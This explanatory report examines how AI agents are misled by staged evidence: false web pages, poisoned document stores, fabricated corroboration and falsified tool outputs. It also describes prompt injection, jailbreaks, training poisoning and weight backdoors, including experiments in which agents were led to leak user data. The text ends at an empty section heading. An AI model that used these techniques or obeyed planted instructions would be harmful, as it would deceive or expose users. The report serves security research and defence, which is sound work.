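# Manipulating AI by staging what it observes

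## What staged evidence is and how it differs from an attack on the model

In AI security, staged evidence means observations that an attacker has arranged so that a system that reads them correctly forms a false belief. Examples include a false price on a web page, a forged invoice in an inbox and a warning sign on a road where nobody is working. The attacker never touches the system's software. A model-level attack targets the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine its behaviour), its training data or the way it processes input, without changing the facts the model observes.

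Staged evidence matters more now that people hand tasks to agents, which are AI models that use tools and take actions over many steps towards a goal. When a chatbot repeats a false claim, the reader can still check it, but an agent that accepts the claim may act on it, for example by spending money, before anyone checks.

Researchers have not settled on one name for the problem. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) coined "attack by content" for misleading an agent with false or selective information that contains no instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, lists something close to it as "malicious data injection". *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats the problem as part of a larger family of hostile web content.

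### From the world to a purchase

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to find and buy the cheapest ticket from London to Rome. The agent has a memory, tools, and a language model that plans and decides. Kim and colleagues divide the tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance.

Airlines and resellers have actual seats, prices and refund practices, which sellers describe on web pages, honestly or otherwise. The agent runs a search and opens some of the results. This step is called retrieval, which means fetching documents from the web or a database and placing them in the model's context, the text and images available to the model when it produces an answer. (In a self-driving car or a drone, a camera or another sensor takes the place of the search.) From the context the model forms a belief,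 for example that one reseller has the lowest price. "Belief" here means only a proposition that the system's later steps rely on, and implies nothing about an inner life. The agent then takes an action, which in this case is filling in the form and paying.

An attacker can interfere at several points on this path. They can tamper with the weights before the traveller types anything, or interfere between the observation and the belief by distorting an image so that the model misreads it. Staged evidence enters before the observation, by changing what is on the page or in front of the sensor, and everything after that can work as designed. If the agent would still buy the wrong ticket after reading every word correctly and reasoning without error from what it read, the evidence was staged.

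An attacker needs little access to stage evidence. Kim and colleagues call such an attacker an external adversary, who cannot interact with the agent but can manipulate material that the agent may retrieve. They describe this position as the "most constrained yet highly realistic" of the three they consider. The attacker still has to get the material read, and can use SEO poisoning, which means getting deceptive pages ranked high in search results, or send the material to the target. Schlichtkrull describes attacks with increasingly narrow targets, from a page left on the web for any agent that finds it, through pages written for one family of models or messages sent to the agents of one company's staff, to bait made for a single agent.

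### Instructions and data

Much of the literature on agent security concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads, and the AI may obey them as if its user had given them. Staged evidence reaches the AI by the same route but causes a different failure. Schlichtkrull separates the two with a grid. One axis is whether the attacker addresses the model directly, as its user, or indirectly, through material the model retrieves. The other is whether the hostile material consists of instructions or data.

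| | Direct: the attacker is the user | Indirect: the attacker plants material |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Classic prompt injection: the user orders the model to drop its rules | Indirect prompt injection: a web page contains an order to send money |
| Data | Persuasive adversarial prompts: the user tells a story that makes a forbidden request seem harmless | Attack by content: a web page makes a false offer that the agent has good reason to accept |

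Two airline examples show how similar the right-hand cells can be. In both, a seller offers tickets on a website for £100. The first seller adds an instruction to ignore competitors, even cheaper ones. The second promises to refund 90% of the price after three days.

The first seller gives its price truthfully, but its web page tells the agent to buy. An agent that compares fares, as its user asked, will find a cheaper one elsewhere and buy that. It goes wrong only if it obeys the page. The second seller gives no orders but makes a promise that, if honest, brings the true cost down to £10 and makes buying the right decision, since the rival fare is £60. An agent that believes the promise when the seller is lying loses its user's money, even though its arithmetic is correct.

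Even a complete defence against injection would therefore not stop staged evidence. A system that never obeyed retrieved text would resist the first seller but still pay the second. Developers have trained models to recognise commands inside retrieved documents, but the refund promise contains no command, and Schlichtkrull points out that wording generally does not distinguish true claims from false ones. Developers also cannot simply make agents harder to persuade, because searching for a low fare is pointless unless web pages can influence the agent's choice. In Schlichtkrull's tests, all 19 language models passed most of the misleading documents on to the user.

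Attack by content and staged evidence overlap, but each covers cases the other doesn't. Staged evidence includes physical scenes and forged sensor readings as well as text. Schlichtkrull counts logical fallacies and loaded language as attack by content, and a careful reader would see through these.

"Botbait", Schlichtkrull's word for disinformation designed to fool AI agents, is a borderline case of staged evidence. The example is a set of fake marketplace listings that warn human buyers away in the hope that automated buyers will still pay. An agent that understood the warning would not be deceived, so these listings exploit careless reading more than they rely on false evidence. Schlichtkrull expects botbait to become more common as agents do, partly because people may have fewer scruples about cheating a machine.

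Kim and colleagues describe a case that begins with the model's own mistake. Language models that write code sometimes invent names of software packages, and they tend to repeat the same ones. An attacker can register a malicious package under one of these names. An agent that then looks for the package finds that it exists and installs it.

### How other attacks compare

Four kinds of attack target the model or its input processing. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the other three. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that keeps it similar to the original but makes the model produce the prediction the attacker wants. In training-data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the model's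 training examples. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters and can use that control to plant a weight backdoor, a hidden behaviour that occurs only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

Road signs show the difference between perturbation and staging. Among known perturbation attacks, Vassilev and colleagues mention altered stop signs that a vision system classified as speed limit signs. A person would still see a stop sign, so the error is in how the system reads it. If a prankster bolts a genuine-looking stop sign to a post on an open road, that sign is staged evidence. The car reads it correctly and stops where it should not.

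The table sets these attacks beside staged evidence and indirect prompt injection.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker alters | How long the effect lasts | Trace it leaves | Does retraining or a patch repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged evidence | The ability to publish, send or place something the system will observe | The apparent facts | While the item stays in view; longer if the agent stores its conclusion | The item itself, which may look ordinary, and a log showing that the agent read it | No component is broken; the system needs other evidence to check against |
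| Indirect prompt injection | The same | The instructions in the context | While the item stays in view; longer if it reaches memory | A command in the material, often invisible to people | Partly: training and filters can make obedience rarer |
| Jailbreak | The ability to write to the model, or to plant a prompt it will read | The request or its framing | Usually one conversation | The prompt, in the log | Partly: developers can train against known prompts, and attackers write new ones |
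| Adversarial perturbation | Control of an input, often with knowledge of the model or many trial queries | Pixels, sounds or characters, with little or no change that a person would notice | While the altered input is present | A distortion, often imperceptible | Partly: training on such inputs helps, without a guarantee |
| Training-data poisoning | A way to get material into the training set | What the model learns | Until the developer retrains or later training wears it away | The poisoned examples, if anyone can find them | Retraining without the examples works; further training on clean data has mixed results |
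| Weight backdoor | Control of the weights or of the process that produces them | The parameters | Potentially the life of the model and its descendants | A change in the weights, with normal behaviour until the trigger appears | Replacing the model works; fine-tuning on clean data can fail |

The last column matters most when responding to an incident. If an agent obeyed a hidden command, the company's engineers can work on fixing that defect. If the agent relied on a false refund promise, they can block the seller or make the agent check such promises, but no update to the weights will identify in advance which sellers will lie. The "partly" entries also deserve some caution, because Vassilev and colleagues observe that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs used in cryptography, and that many defences are used because they seem to work in practice.

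Staged evidence is also harder to trace than a weight backdoor, which remains in a model the developer can examine. It leaves the model itself unaltered, and the page that misled the model is controlled by somebody else, who may since have edited or deleted it. Investigators must then rely on provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and who has altered it, and agents do not always keep one. Franklin and colleagues list tracing a bad output back to the content that caused it as one of the three main obstacles to defence.

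Evidence for the weight-backdoor row comes from *Malice in Agentland*, by Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), who used small Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, both from families released in 2024 and since superseded. They planted a backdoor that made an agent leak user data when it met a trigger, then fine-tuned the compromised models on thousands of clean examples. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench, a test of agents that use business tools, and every time on WebArena, a test of agents that browse websites. They had poisoned between a quarter and a half of the original fine-tuning data, which is a large share. In a separate run with 5% poisoning, they applied reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent only for finishing its task. Task success rose by about ten percentage points, and the backdoor's success rate stayed above 99% because leaking the data did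 not stop the agent from finishing.

In the same study, a detector that inspects changes in the weights caught every attack. It also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks, so it is useless in practice without better calibration data.

### Where the border blurs

A page that an attacker plants for agents to read today may enter a model's training data next year. Developers train language models on large amounts of public text, including personal websites and blogs, so anyone can write something that might end up in a training set, as Anthropic notes in its account of a poisoning experiment from October 2025. It was unclear how much text an attacker would have to write. Earlier studies had assumed a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount for a large model.

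The experiment, which Anthropic ran with the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners, suggests that the share of training data that is poisoned is the wrong measure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) describes how the team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The aim was to produce a model that writes normally until the trigger appears and then outputs gibberish.

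The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which indicates how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly degraded writing, and in the successful attacks the rise was above 200 by the end of training.

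The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. For Llama, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. In another test, they gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

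The experiment used models far smaller than leading commercial ones, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main obstacle is getting any chosen page into the training set, rather than the number of pages. The poisoned documents also taught the model to associate a phrase with a behaviour, and made no claims that might convince it of something, such as that a reseller gives refunds. So the experiment shows that a few hundred public pages could carry an attack on the model, but not that a few hundred pages of false claims would give it false beliefs.

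*Malice in Agentland* describes a more direct route from an agent's surroundings into a model's weights. Developers often build a cheaper agent by recording a strong "teacher" model as it works through tasks on websites or with tools, then fine-tuning a smaller "student" on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues asked what happens if an attacker controls one of the sites or tools the teacher uses. They call this environment poisoning, and the attacker needs no access to the training data to do it.

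In the τ-Bench version, a tool that looked like a routine compliance logger returned text with a hidden instruction to send the user's details to an outside server. In the WebArena version, the instruction was in the code of web pages, where people wouldn't see it. The teacher sometimes obeyed, and the recording then went into the training set as an example of good work. In the WebArena version, this happened despite two further model-driven checks. Poisoned examples made up 5% of the τ-Bench data (200 of about 4,000) and 2.3% of the WebArena data (1,242 of about 54,000).

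The researchers then showed each student the same injected text. Before fine-tuning, it had worked 17% of the time in τ-Bench and 41% in WebArena. Afterwards, it worked 100% and 91.65% of the time. Task success also rose, from about 23% to 44% on τ-Bench and from under 1% to 16% on WebArena, so a developer who measured only performance would have seen only improvement.

Four off-the-shelf safety filters did poorly at screening the recordings. The best caught 69% of the poisoned web examples, which would have left more than enough to implant the behaviour. On τ-Bench, the filter with the highest detection rate caught 21% of the poisoned examples and also flagged half of the harmless data.

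All of these poisoned sites and tools carried instructions, so the attack begins as indirect prompt injection and ends as a model-level attack. Boisvert and colleagues did not try a version without instructions. For example, a student might learn to trust false refund offers if it were trained on recordings, marked as successes, of a teacher repeatedly falling for them.

An agent's long-term memory also blurs the line between staged evidence and an attack on the model, though to a lesser degree. If the agent reads a staged page claiming that a reseller gives refunds and saves the claim to memory, the false belief can persist after the page is gone. Kim and colleagues class memory poisoning as an internal attack because they assume the attacker can access the memory store directly. But Franklin and colleagues cite work in which a series of crafted interactions got malicious records written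 into memory without direct access, which suggests that an outsider can poison memory too.

### The six classes of agent trap

Franklin and colleagues define an agent trap as content inside a web page or other digital resource, engineered to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent. The attacker succeeds by "altering the environment rather than the model". They sort traps into six classes by the part of the agent's operation they target. Staged evidence and injection both fit the definition, and the classes do not separate them. The last column of the table below, which is not part of the original scheme, applies the distinction between data and instructions to each class.

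| Class | Target | What the attacker does | Staged evidence or injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Hides commands in page code, in image or sound files or behind formatting, or serves them only to visiting agents | Injection |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slants the wording of a source; disguises a malicious request as research or training; spreads a story about the model's own character | Mixed: the disguised request is injection, the other two contain no commands |
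| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Puts false statements in a document store; plants memories that turn harmful later; corrupts the examples or rewards from which an agent learns on the job | Mixed: false statements are staged evidence, stored commands are injection |
| Behavioural control | Action | Plants jailbreaks, orders to leak data, or orders to start sub-agents that serve the attacker | Injection |
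| Systemic | Groups of agents | Sends false or coordinating signals to many agents; invents identities; splits a hostile prompt into harmless-looking pieces | Mostly staged evidence; the split prompt is injection |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Uses the agent to tire, mislead or trick the person who approves its work | Either |

The clearest example of staged evidence in the scheme is what Franklin and colleagues call RAG knowledge poisoning. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model retrieves documents and answers from them. An attacker puts false statements on sites that the system collects from, or in a file uploaded to a company's shared wiki, and the agent treats them as fact.

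Even this case can contain a technical component. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who tune the wording of a false passage until the retrieval software scores it as a close match for the question they expect. The same document then exploits the retriever through its tuned wording and misleads the model with its false statement.

Slanted wording is less clearly a form of staged evidence. Franklin and colleagues cite experiments in which arithmetic problems with the same logical content drew different answers depending on whether they used "more", "less" or "equal". A model that processed the text correctly would give the same answer each time, so this framing exploits a flaw in the model, and better training might reduce it. Leaving out the unfavourable facts doesn't depend on such a flaw, because even a model that reads a page perfectly can't recover from it what the writer omitted.

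Several of the systemic traps work only through false signals. Franklin and colleagues cite attacks on navigation apps in which fake vehicles, or "ghost riders", reported their positions. The apps processed each report as designed, inferred traffic conditions that did not exist, and sent drivers into a single chokepoint. Franklin and colleagues also suggest that one fabricated financial report could set off a chain of automated selling among trading agents that react to one another's moves. They base this on the "flash crash" of 2010, in which a single large automated sell order started a similar spiral without a forged report.

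Franklin, the paper's lead author, wrote on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The paper makes a weaker claim, calling the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes more theoretical and the split prompt still largely hypothetical. Much of the support it cites for the systemic class comes from game theory, pricing algorithms and financial markets, and only a few of the studies tested attacks on groups of language-model agents. The paper also notes that many of its categories have no standard benchmark, so nobody can yet say how well the agents in use would withstand these traps.

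## Theory: why sound reasoning does not protect against false evidence

Economists, statisticians and network researchers developed much of the theory of why staged evidence can mislead an agent that reasons correctly, some of it long before language-model agents existed.

### The formal threat model

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, write an agent as a function A. It takes a query q and the state of the environment e, and returns a response, A(q, e). The environment consists of whatever the agent's tools return, such as search results and database records. The attacker applies a transformation τ (tau) to the environment such that

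A(q, τ(e)) ≠ A(q, e).

The function A is the same on both sides because the attacker cannot access the agent's weights, internal state or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The attacker can change what the tools return, for example by manipulating search rankings or adding documents to a knowledge base. Zhan and colleagues call this attacker a Man-in-the-Tool, after the man-in-the-middle of network security, who intercepts messages between two parties. They assume that the agent can compare its observations with one another and express doubt, but has no independent way to verify them.

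The inequality requires only that the answer change, so it covers more than staged evidence. A page with hidden commands satisfies it, and so does a correction that turns a wrong answer into a right one. For evidence to count as staged, it must also be true that the agent could have received the same observations if the false claim were true.

If an honest reseller would have published exactly the same page as the reseller with the false refund promise, the agent receives the same input in both cases and returns the same answer. If it buys from the honest reseller, as it should, it also buys from the liar. An agent that chooses partly at random does no better, because it buys with the same probability either way. Better reasoning improves the function A, but A still gives the same answer to identical inputs.

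How easily an attacker can get into this position depends on the system. Zhan and colleagues test the model with POTEMKIN, a harness that falsifies tool outputs. They consider the attack most feasible where agents choose third-party tools by their descriptions or where users can add documents to a document store. They rate it moderately feasible against agents that search the web, and less feasible against agents confined to a fixed set of interfaces.

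### The grounding paradox

Developers connect models to outside sources partly to stop the models from inventing facts. Deferring to a source reduces invention, but it also gives whoever controls the source more influence over the answer. Zhan and colleagues call this the grounding paradox. They add that training tends to discourage models from disputing the information they are given, although earlier work found that agents can notice inconsistent tool outputs when prompted to look for them.

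Ordinary testing can miss the problem. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model is wrong on 20% of questions when it answers from memory, and its sources are wrong on 5%. If it always defers to the sources, its error rate falls from 20% to 5%, and a developer who measures the average will rightly conclude that deferring improves accuracy. But an attacker places errors where they are profitable rather than at random. If the target is a question about one reseller's refund terms, an agent that always defers will always answer that question incorrectly.

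Real models defer to outside sources more than an ideal reasoner would. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on twelve models from four families. They measured the probability each model assigned to various answers, then showed it an answer from an outside source and measured the change. A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives its earlier opinion full weight when adding new evidence. On arithmetic problems, the models gave their earlier opinion only 0.20 to 0.65 of that weight.

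Being able to spot an error did not reliably help either. Some models correctly rejected a proposed answer when Kawada and Kellis asked them to check it, then adopted it when solving the problem. This happened 93% to 100% of the time in a set of logic problems.

### Five reports from one author

Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false.

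Suppose an agent gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. It then finds five reports supporting the claim, each three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If five people wrote the reports independently, the agent should multiply the odds by 3 five times, which gives 243 to 9, or about 96% confidence. If one person wrote all five, the last four add no evidence. The agent should multiply the odds by 3 only once, which gives 3 to 9, or 25% confidence.

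An agent that isn't sure who wrote the reports should have a confidence between the two figures, often nearer the lower one than one might expect. Suppose each report appears in 60% of true cases and 20% of false ones, and the agent sees a 10% chance that a single author is behind all five. Its confidence should then be about 42%. Five independent reports of a false claim are very unlikely, whereas one determined author can produce them at will, so if the claim is false, the five reports probably came from a single author.

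Models differ greatly in whether they make this adjustment. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models invented scenarios in which sources disagreed, and varied whether supporting reports came from separate observations or traced back to the same one. In the most tightly controlled scenarios, this difference changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0 and GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. GPT-6 Sol did, however, reverse its choice every time the researchers swapped the track records of two sources.

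Models can also notice a relevant fact without using it. Qwen3.8-27B could say which of two sources had the better record 99.5% of the time, but its choices did not change at all when Zhang and colleagues swapped the records. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models prefer credible sources, but that repeating a claim can overturn this preference, and that instructions in the prompt do not sufficiently correct this effect.

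### Faking independence

An agent could try to count only separate sources. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how difficult this is without a trusted authority. It considered peer-to-peer networks in which strangers' computers store copies of one another's files. Several copies protect a file only if they are on different computers, but participants see each other only as names on a network, so one participant can pose as many. This is called a Sybil attack.

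Participants can test newcomers themselves, for example by setting each one a computational puzzle that takes up an ordinary machine's full capacity. Douceur proved that an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can still pass as ten participants. If the tests don't all happen at once, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each one and create unlimited identities.

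Relying on existing members to vouch for newcomers fails too. If three vouchers are enough, three colluding members can admit any number of fictitious ones. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even a lone attacker with minimal resources can gain several identities by showing a different one to each group of three. The attack fails only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests every identity at the same time, and admission requires more vouchers than there are dishonest or faulty participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large system.

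The proofs concern computers on a network, so they apply to websites only by analogy, but in some respects the web is easier to exploit. Search agents do not require the sites they read to solve puzzles. Domain registration ensures that two sites have different names, but they can still have the same owner. Links and citations are a form of vouching, and an attacker's sites can cite one another. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a corroboration trap, because an agent that cross-checks a claim finds a consensus that the attacker has fabricated.

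The number of pages an attacker needs also grows slowly as the claim becomes less plausible. If an agent treats every page as independent and three times as likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false, four pages raise its confidence in the claim from 10% to 90%. Reaching 90% takes seven pages when the agent starts at 1%, and nine when it starts at 0.1%.

### How staging harms honest reporters

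Suppose a detailed customer review confirming a refund appears in 90% of cases where the refund offer is real and 5% of cases where it is false. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18. An agent that is initially 10% confident the offer is real should become 67% confident after seeing such a review.

Now suppose attackers stage a review in 30% of the false cases. In the other 70%, a misleading review still turns up 5% of the time, so the share of false cases with a review becomes 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 33.5%. The ratio falls to 90/33.5, or about 2.7, and the same review raises the agent's confidence from 10% to only 23%.

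Honest customers are writing the same reviews as before, but a careful reader has good reason to believe them less. An agent that ignores the staging and keeps using the old ratio will be 67% confident that an offer is real when only 23% of such offers are. To correct for this, the agent needs an estimate of how often attackers stage reviews. It may not have one, and attackers can change how often they do it.

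The absence of a review keeps most of its value as evidence that an offer is false. Two-thirds of the false offers still have no review, compared with a tenth of the real ones, so the probability that an offer without a review is real should drop from 10% to below 2%.

### Steering a judge who knows the strategy

People who know exactly how someone is trying to influence them can still be influenced. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt and decides how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must report the full result honestly.

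Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation leads to 30 convictions. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge convicts 60 people, knowing that half of them are innocent.

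The judge has made no error. Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs after the investigation average out to the belief beforehand, a condition that Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. Here the judge is 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in 40, which averages out to the initial 30%. The investigation doesn't help the judge, since acquitting everyone would also have produced 70 correct verdicts out of 100.

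Attackers who stage evidence don't have to report honestly, but this freedom can hurt them if the reader knows about it. A prosecutor who could invent any result would always report guilt, so the judge would ignore the reports and acquit everyone. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models cases between guaranteed honesty and free invention, where a report is genuine with some probability, the sender dictates it otherwise, and the reader can't tell which happened.

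In the courtroom example, a prosecutor who can dictate up to three-sevenths of the reports (about 43%) can still get 60 convictions by making the genuine investigations incriminate fewer innocent people. Above that share, the judge stops trusting any of the reports and convicts nobody. So false reports can persuade an informed reader only while enough of the other reports are honest.

### The limit on detection

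Instead of weighing doubtful evidence, an agent could try to recognise staged items and discard them. Any fixed test for staging amounts to a list of observations that trigger an alarm. The test's true-positive rate is the probability that a staged observation is on the list, and its false-positive rate is the probability that a genuine one is. The total variation distance between staged and genuine observations is the largest gap between these two probabilities that any list can achieve. It follows that

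true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance.

The distance is 0 when staged and genuine observations have the same probability distribution, and 1 when no observation could come from both. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives the same limit in another form for detecting AI-written text. If both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − distance)/2. A better classifier cannot remove the overlap, because it is in the observations themselves.

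*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) notes that its version of the limit holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to staged evidence. By its calculation, catching 90% of cases with a 1% false-alarm rate requires a distance of at least 0.89 between the two distributions.

When staged pages are rare, even a fairly accurate test for them can produce mostly false alarms. In an example from Schnell, applied here to web pages, a test catches 95% of staged pages and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. Among 10,000 pages of which 100 are staged, it flags 95 staged pages and 495 genuine ones, so only 16% of its alarms are correct.

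An attacker needs to imitate only one plausible genuine source, not the average one. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) shows that no test can reliably detect machine text edited to match even one plausible human source exactly. Similarly, a fake reseller needs to look like only one kind of honest reseller.

Imperfect imitations become easier to detect as they accumulate. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if two distributions differ at all, the total variation distance between sets of samples from them approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sets grow. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 60% of an attacker's pages and 50% of genuine ones. On a single page, a test for the phrase can achieve a true-positive rate at most ten percentage points above its false-positive rate. With 500 independent pages from the same source, a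 test that counts the phrase can catch about 99% of attackers with about 1% false alarms. However, the defender has to know that the pages share a source, and an attacker who makes one page for one agent leaves only one sample.

An attacker who wants to avoid detection altogether may have to accept a weaker effect. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies attackers who replace what an automated decision-maker observes. In its simplest example, the system being observed starts in one of two states, with probabilities of one-third and two-thirds. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the victim's expected reward from 1 to 0, but also reverses how often each state appears, which the victim can notice over many rounds. To keep the usual frequencies, the attacker must show the true state half the time when the system is in the more common state. The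 victim then keeps an expected reward of one-sixth. By the same reasoning, a dishonest reseller who wanted a refund record indistinguishable from an honest reseller's would have to pay refunds.

Only information from another channel can expose a perfect imitation. Schnell describes getting this information as changing the experiment. For example, an examiner can question a student about an essay, or a verifier can read a signed record of how someone produced it, though a valid signature does not prove that the record is true or complete. An agent could ask the airline whether the reseller's bookings are valid. It still could not detect a perfect imitation of both the page and the airline's reply, but an attacker who can copy the page may not control the reply.

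### What real attackers can do

Luo and colleagues' survey of search agents covers 34 studies and ranks attackers by capability. It focuses on deep-research agents, which run many searches on one question and write a report with citations. The third column below gives the number of studies that assume each capability level; some assume more than one. The last column applies this report's definition of staged evidence to each level.

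| Level | What the attacker can do | Studies | Can they stage evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing; there is no attacker, only natural failures such as invented references | 1 | No |
| C1 | Publish their own web pages | 23 | Yes, if the agent finds the pages |
| C2 | Edit pages that belong to others, such as forum threads and wikis | 3 | Yes, with the page's existing ranking and reputation |
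| C3 | Insert entries into search results, through adverts or a compromised search tool | 2 | Yes, and placement is assured |
| C4 | Submit requests to the agent as its user | 5 | Not in this role, which is direct manipulation |
| C5 | Watch the agent's queries or network traffic | 2 | Not alone, but they can learn what to stage |
| C6 | Control a supplier, such as a search service, web crawler or tool server | 0 | Yes, with control over much of what the agent sees |

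The levels are not strictly ordered by how much an attacker can do to an agent's evidence, since a C5 attacker only watches and can do less than a C1 attacker. Zhan and colleagues' transformation τ, which can alter anything the tools return, fits C6 best. None of the 34 studies examines C6, although POTEMKIN, which is not one of them, simulates something close to it.

Most real attackers have much less control. A C1 attacker adds pages to a collection written mostly by other people, and the agent can run another search. The assumption that an agent has no independent way to check is therefore too pessimistic for well-covered subjects. It is more realistic in a data void, a subject with so little reliable material that a few pages dominate the search results.

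Attackers also know less than theoretical work often assumes. Studies of poisoned document stores commonly assume that the attacker knows the question and can examine the retrieval software. Luo and colleagues observe that attackers on the open web usually don't know the user's exact queries, the model or its prompts, and that a deep-research agent keeps rewriting its own queries. Many rounds of searching can dilute the effect of a single false page, or amplify it if the agent reads the page early and plans its later searches around it.

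Cost constrains some attackers more than others. Building five convincing websites with separate histories takes time and money, so a Sybil attack on the web is worthwhile only if the sites deceive enough agents or one valuable target. A C2 attacker avoids much of this expense by editing a page that already has readers and a good search ranking. Such edits also undermine the common defence of trusting authoritative sources, because they put the attacker's false sentence on an authoritative site.

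The assumptions about the reader mostly err in the other direction, making agents look safer than they are. The judge in the courtroom example knows the prosecutor's strategy and weighs every result correctly. An agent on the web rarely knows who is trying to influence it or how often, and the models that Kawada and Kellis tested gave too little weight to their own prior opinion. In the example of five reports by one author, a model that gave its prior 0.4 of the proper weight would end up about 55% confident instead of 25%, even if it knew that one person wrote all five.

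## Experiments with planted documents and falsified search results

No reasoner can detect a perfect imitation, but most staged evidence is far from perfect, so researchers have to measure how often models accept it. They usually plant false text in the material a model reads, ask it questions and count the wrong answers.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced an attack on systems that answer from a store of documents. An attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds texts that match the question closely enough for the system to retrieve them and that lead the model to the wrong answer. In one test, adding five such texts per question to a store of about 2.7 million genuine ones produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The size of the store gave little protection because the model reads only the few texts that best match the question. A follow-up, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against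 Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), showed that an attacker could still manipulate the answers with only one planted text per question.

### POTEMKIN: false search results

Zhan and colleagues used POTEMKIN, their harness for falsifying tool outputs, to apply the idea to agents. They ran it more than 11,000 times on agents built on five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make ten tool calls per task.

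In the first set of experiments, the agents judged the truth of 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with known verdicts. POTEMKIN replaced one, three or five of every ten search results with false passages. Gemini 2.5 models wrote these passages so that no agent would read text from its own model. The researchers counted wrong verdicts, excluding runs in which the agent declined to give a verdict.

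The agents were wrong 7.9% of the time with clean results, 40.2% with one false result in ten, 55.8% with three, and 57.9% with five, so most of the increase came from the first false result. The agents were evidently not siding with the majority of the results, although the other nine may not have addressed the claim as directly.

The false passages came in three styles. A neutral style, like that of a news agency, misled each of the five agents most often, with 54.8% wrong verdicts overall, compared with 42.4% for a formal style full of citations and statistics and 36.9% for a vague, gossipy style. Zhan and colleagues suggest that models have learned in training to distrust text obviously written to persuade, but not text that sounds like plain fact.

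One example is the claim that New Zealand's 2020 abortion law allows controversial abortion methods. The dataset rates this claim as false. A planted snippet stated in a neutral tone that the law had removed abortion from the Crimes Act and did not prohibit particular procedures. GPT-4o judged the claim true with high confidence.

Another experiment compared claims that differed only in how confidently they were worded, such as "results suggest" versus "results prove". The agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of hedged true claims and 6.8% of confident ones. False claims fooled them at similar rates whether hedged (43.1%) or confident (45.7%). Zhan and colleagues call this the "Punishment of Honesty" and warn that an attacker could suppress a true claim by adding hedges to it.

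The evidence for this effect is thin. Judging from the percentages, the five agents together wrongly rejected about ten true claims when they were hedged and about five when they were stated confidently. The whole difference came from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated both wordings alike, and Qwen2.5 did slightly better on the hedged claims.

### POTEMKIN: loops of fake citations

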